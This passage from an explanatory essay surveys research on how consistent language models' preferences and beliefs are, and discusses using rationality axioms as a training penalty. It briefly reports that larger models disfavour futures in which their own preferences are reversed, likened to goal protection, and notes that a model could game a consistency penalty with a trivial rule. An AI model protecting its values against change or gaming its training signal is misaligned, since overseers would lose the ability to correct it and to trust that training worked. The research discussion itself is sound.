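Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest consistency on religion and personal freedom, and the highest on life and species. They suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. If so, the models are inconsistent because they imitate many people who disagree, though each person might be consistent.

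### What reasoning changes

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four axioms of expected utility theory and also found that they complied more when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning models tended to calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the higher one. For instance, if offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, such a model would calculate that the gamble is worth $10 on average and take it.

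The axioms would also allow a model to dislike risk and take the $5. But maximising expected money is the standard method in the textbook problems that models see in training, so the models may have learned how to answer such questions rather than a preference for money. The method also has gaps. When Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, chose between a known 50% chance of winning and an unknown chance, it strongly favoured the known one, although nothing in the question suggested the unknown chance was worse.

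A prompt could also change the models' choices much more than their consistency. Tak and colleagues told models to respond as if they were afraid. Even when told to be only mildly afraid, the models stopped gambling altogether, but their compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. We would expect this if consistency does not determine what a reasoner prefers.

Consistency in beliefs is uneven too. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models give a conjunction, such as "she is a bank clerk and a feminist", a higher probability than one of its parts, such as "she is a bank clerk". Claude Opus 4.6 never made this mistake in English. But other questions involved probabilities that should steadily rise or fall as some factor increases, as the chance of a flood should rise with the forecast rainfall. On these, its estimates moved the wrong way 29.2% of the time. The rates for the other four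 models were between 27.8% and 33.3%.

The conjunction mistake is among the best-known examples in psychology, so models may have learned to avoid it in particular. It may also be easier to avoid than other mistakes. In either case, passing a famous test of rationality is weak evidence that a model tends to be consistent in general.

Some inconsistency is just randomness in how a model produces an answer. Qian and He, in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, asked GPT-5.5 the same difficult mathematics problems repeatedly. It solved about 82% of the problems at least once, but on average only 57% of its answers were correct. The model had no conflicting goal that favored wrong answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that researchers often judge models by standards that differ from the ones their training rewarded, which is another reason for caution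 about calling models irrational.

### Whether consistency grows with capability

The claim that more capable models have more coherent values comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave 23 models pairs of events drawn from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which event the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Ajayi and colleagues took the statements for their ladders from this paper.

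For each model, they then estimated an average utility for every event and how much that utility varied. These numbers predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all groups of three events formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected if a model settled each pair by flipping a coin.

This is strong evidence that the choices have a structure, since coin flips would hardly ever produce one. But a rate just under 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles among the 20.7 million possible groups of three. Wasson and colleagues' results are also a reason to treat combined answers with care, because a model can have an average ranking that it follows in neither order. Ajayi and colleagues tested newer models in a different way and found no steady increase in coherence with size. However, smaller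 models now often learn from larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

The largest models weren't consistent in every respect, even by Mazeika and colleagues' own measures. The researchers gave models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, and larger models' choices fitted it better than smaller models' did. Discounting of this kind can make an agent reverse its plans, but the researchers didn't test whether the models would do so.

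Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing reflective stability when they asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their stronger preferences had reversed. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its goals, but the models were only comparing descriptions and could not edit themselves. The researchers say their results don't indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

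An earlier study found that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison between countries with two kinds of scale. When every option on the scale favoured one country or the other, GPT-4o again showed unequal preferences. When the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

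Khan and colleagues conclude that the format of the question largely created the apparent preferences. An indifferent bread distributor who always takes the first option on the list also chooses in a regular pattern, and a model forced to choose between equal lives may fall back on some weak association with the countries' names. But developers also train models to give fair-sounding answers, and "no preference" is an obvious one. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such a bias if asked directly. To learn which answer reflects how the model would act, researchers would need to observe decisions that don't look like a survey about the value of lives.

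Other changes of format also had large effects. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the answer's number instead of its words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than people in different countries typically differ. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to give reasons before choosing changed their average preference on three of six cultural dimensions. Reasoning before answering may therefore change the preferences a model expresses, as well as make them more consistent.

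Researchers don't agree on how to measure completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treated it as decisiveness, so a model that chose each option half the time would score badly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures how much probability a model puts on the options offered rather than on other replies, so the same model could score perfectly. Neither measure distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, because neither tests whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice.

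### Axioms as a training signal

Developers might be able to train models to be consistent instead of waiting for consistency to emerge. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the axioms to evaluate and train models. A consistency test uses only the model's own answers, so it does not need people to say which answers are better, as ordinary preference training does. A computer could generate the questions, measure how far the answers conflict and penalise the model accordingly. Andrews describes three ways to calculate the penalty but reports no experiments with the method.

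One penalty measures inconsistency in beliefs. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60%. By those probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20 and returns exactly $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The penalty is the largest guaranteed loss per dollar of the tickets' face value, which here is 10 cents, because the model loses 20 cents on tickets with a combined face value of $2. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, the penalty is zero exactly when the model's answers could all come from a single set of probabilities.

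Another is for choices under a budget. Suppose the model has $10 to spend each day:

| | Price of apples | Price of bread | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On each day the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left over, so Monday's choice reveals a preference for Monday's basket and Tuesday's choice reveals the opposite. No utility function that values more of each good can explain both purchases. To measure the conflict, Andrews shrinks the budgets used in these comparisons until neither choice reveals a preference between the baskets. That happens just below 80% of the original budget, so the penalty is 0.2.

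Andrews reports an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on this measure. But its choices involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so it had few chances to contradict itself. A harder test could use many goods.

The last penalty tests whether the model's beliefs and preferences fit together. The model divides its money between assets that each pay out in one state of the world. Suppose one asset pays out if it rains and the other if it's sunny. One day the rain asset costs more than the sunshine asset, and the model buys more of it. Another day the sunshine asset costs more, and the model buys more of that. If the model dislikes risk, the first purchase makes sense only if it thinks rain is more likely, and the second only if it thinks sunshine is. If its view of the weather hasn't changed, no single set of probabilities and utilities explains both purchases.

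Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster or a shopper. A model can play many characters, and if it answers cautiously as a pensioner and recklessly as a gambler, the two characters may each be consistent and simply disagree with each other, like the husband and wife who disagreed about sofas.

A model that passed every consistency test could still have terrible preferences. A paperclip maximiser that spent its whole budget on paperclips, whatever they cost, would receive no penalty. A forecaster in a desert could give rain a 99% chance every day, and no rain a 1% chance, without being open to a Dutch book on those bets. Andrews also points out that such tests can allow bad beliefs and utilities, and presents the penalties as an addition to other kinds of training.

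A model might reduce its penalty without coming to care about anything. If it always spent half its budget on apples and half on bread, its purchases would be perfectly consistent. It could learn this rule for shopping questions and still contradict itself everywhere else. Andrews therefore suggests varying the problems and their wording, perhaps with a second model that looks for questions the first will answer inconsistently.

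If such training worked, inconsistent preferences would disappear because a developer had penalised them, not because they had stopped the model from reasoning. The developer would also have to decide which axioms to enforce. For example, a developer who enforced all of expected utility theory would penalise a model for preferring known risks to unknown ones, and Andrews notes that some people might want a system facing real uncertainty to have that preference.
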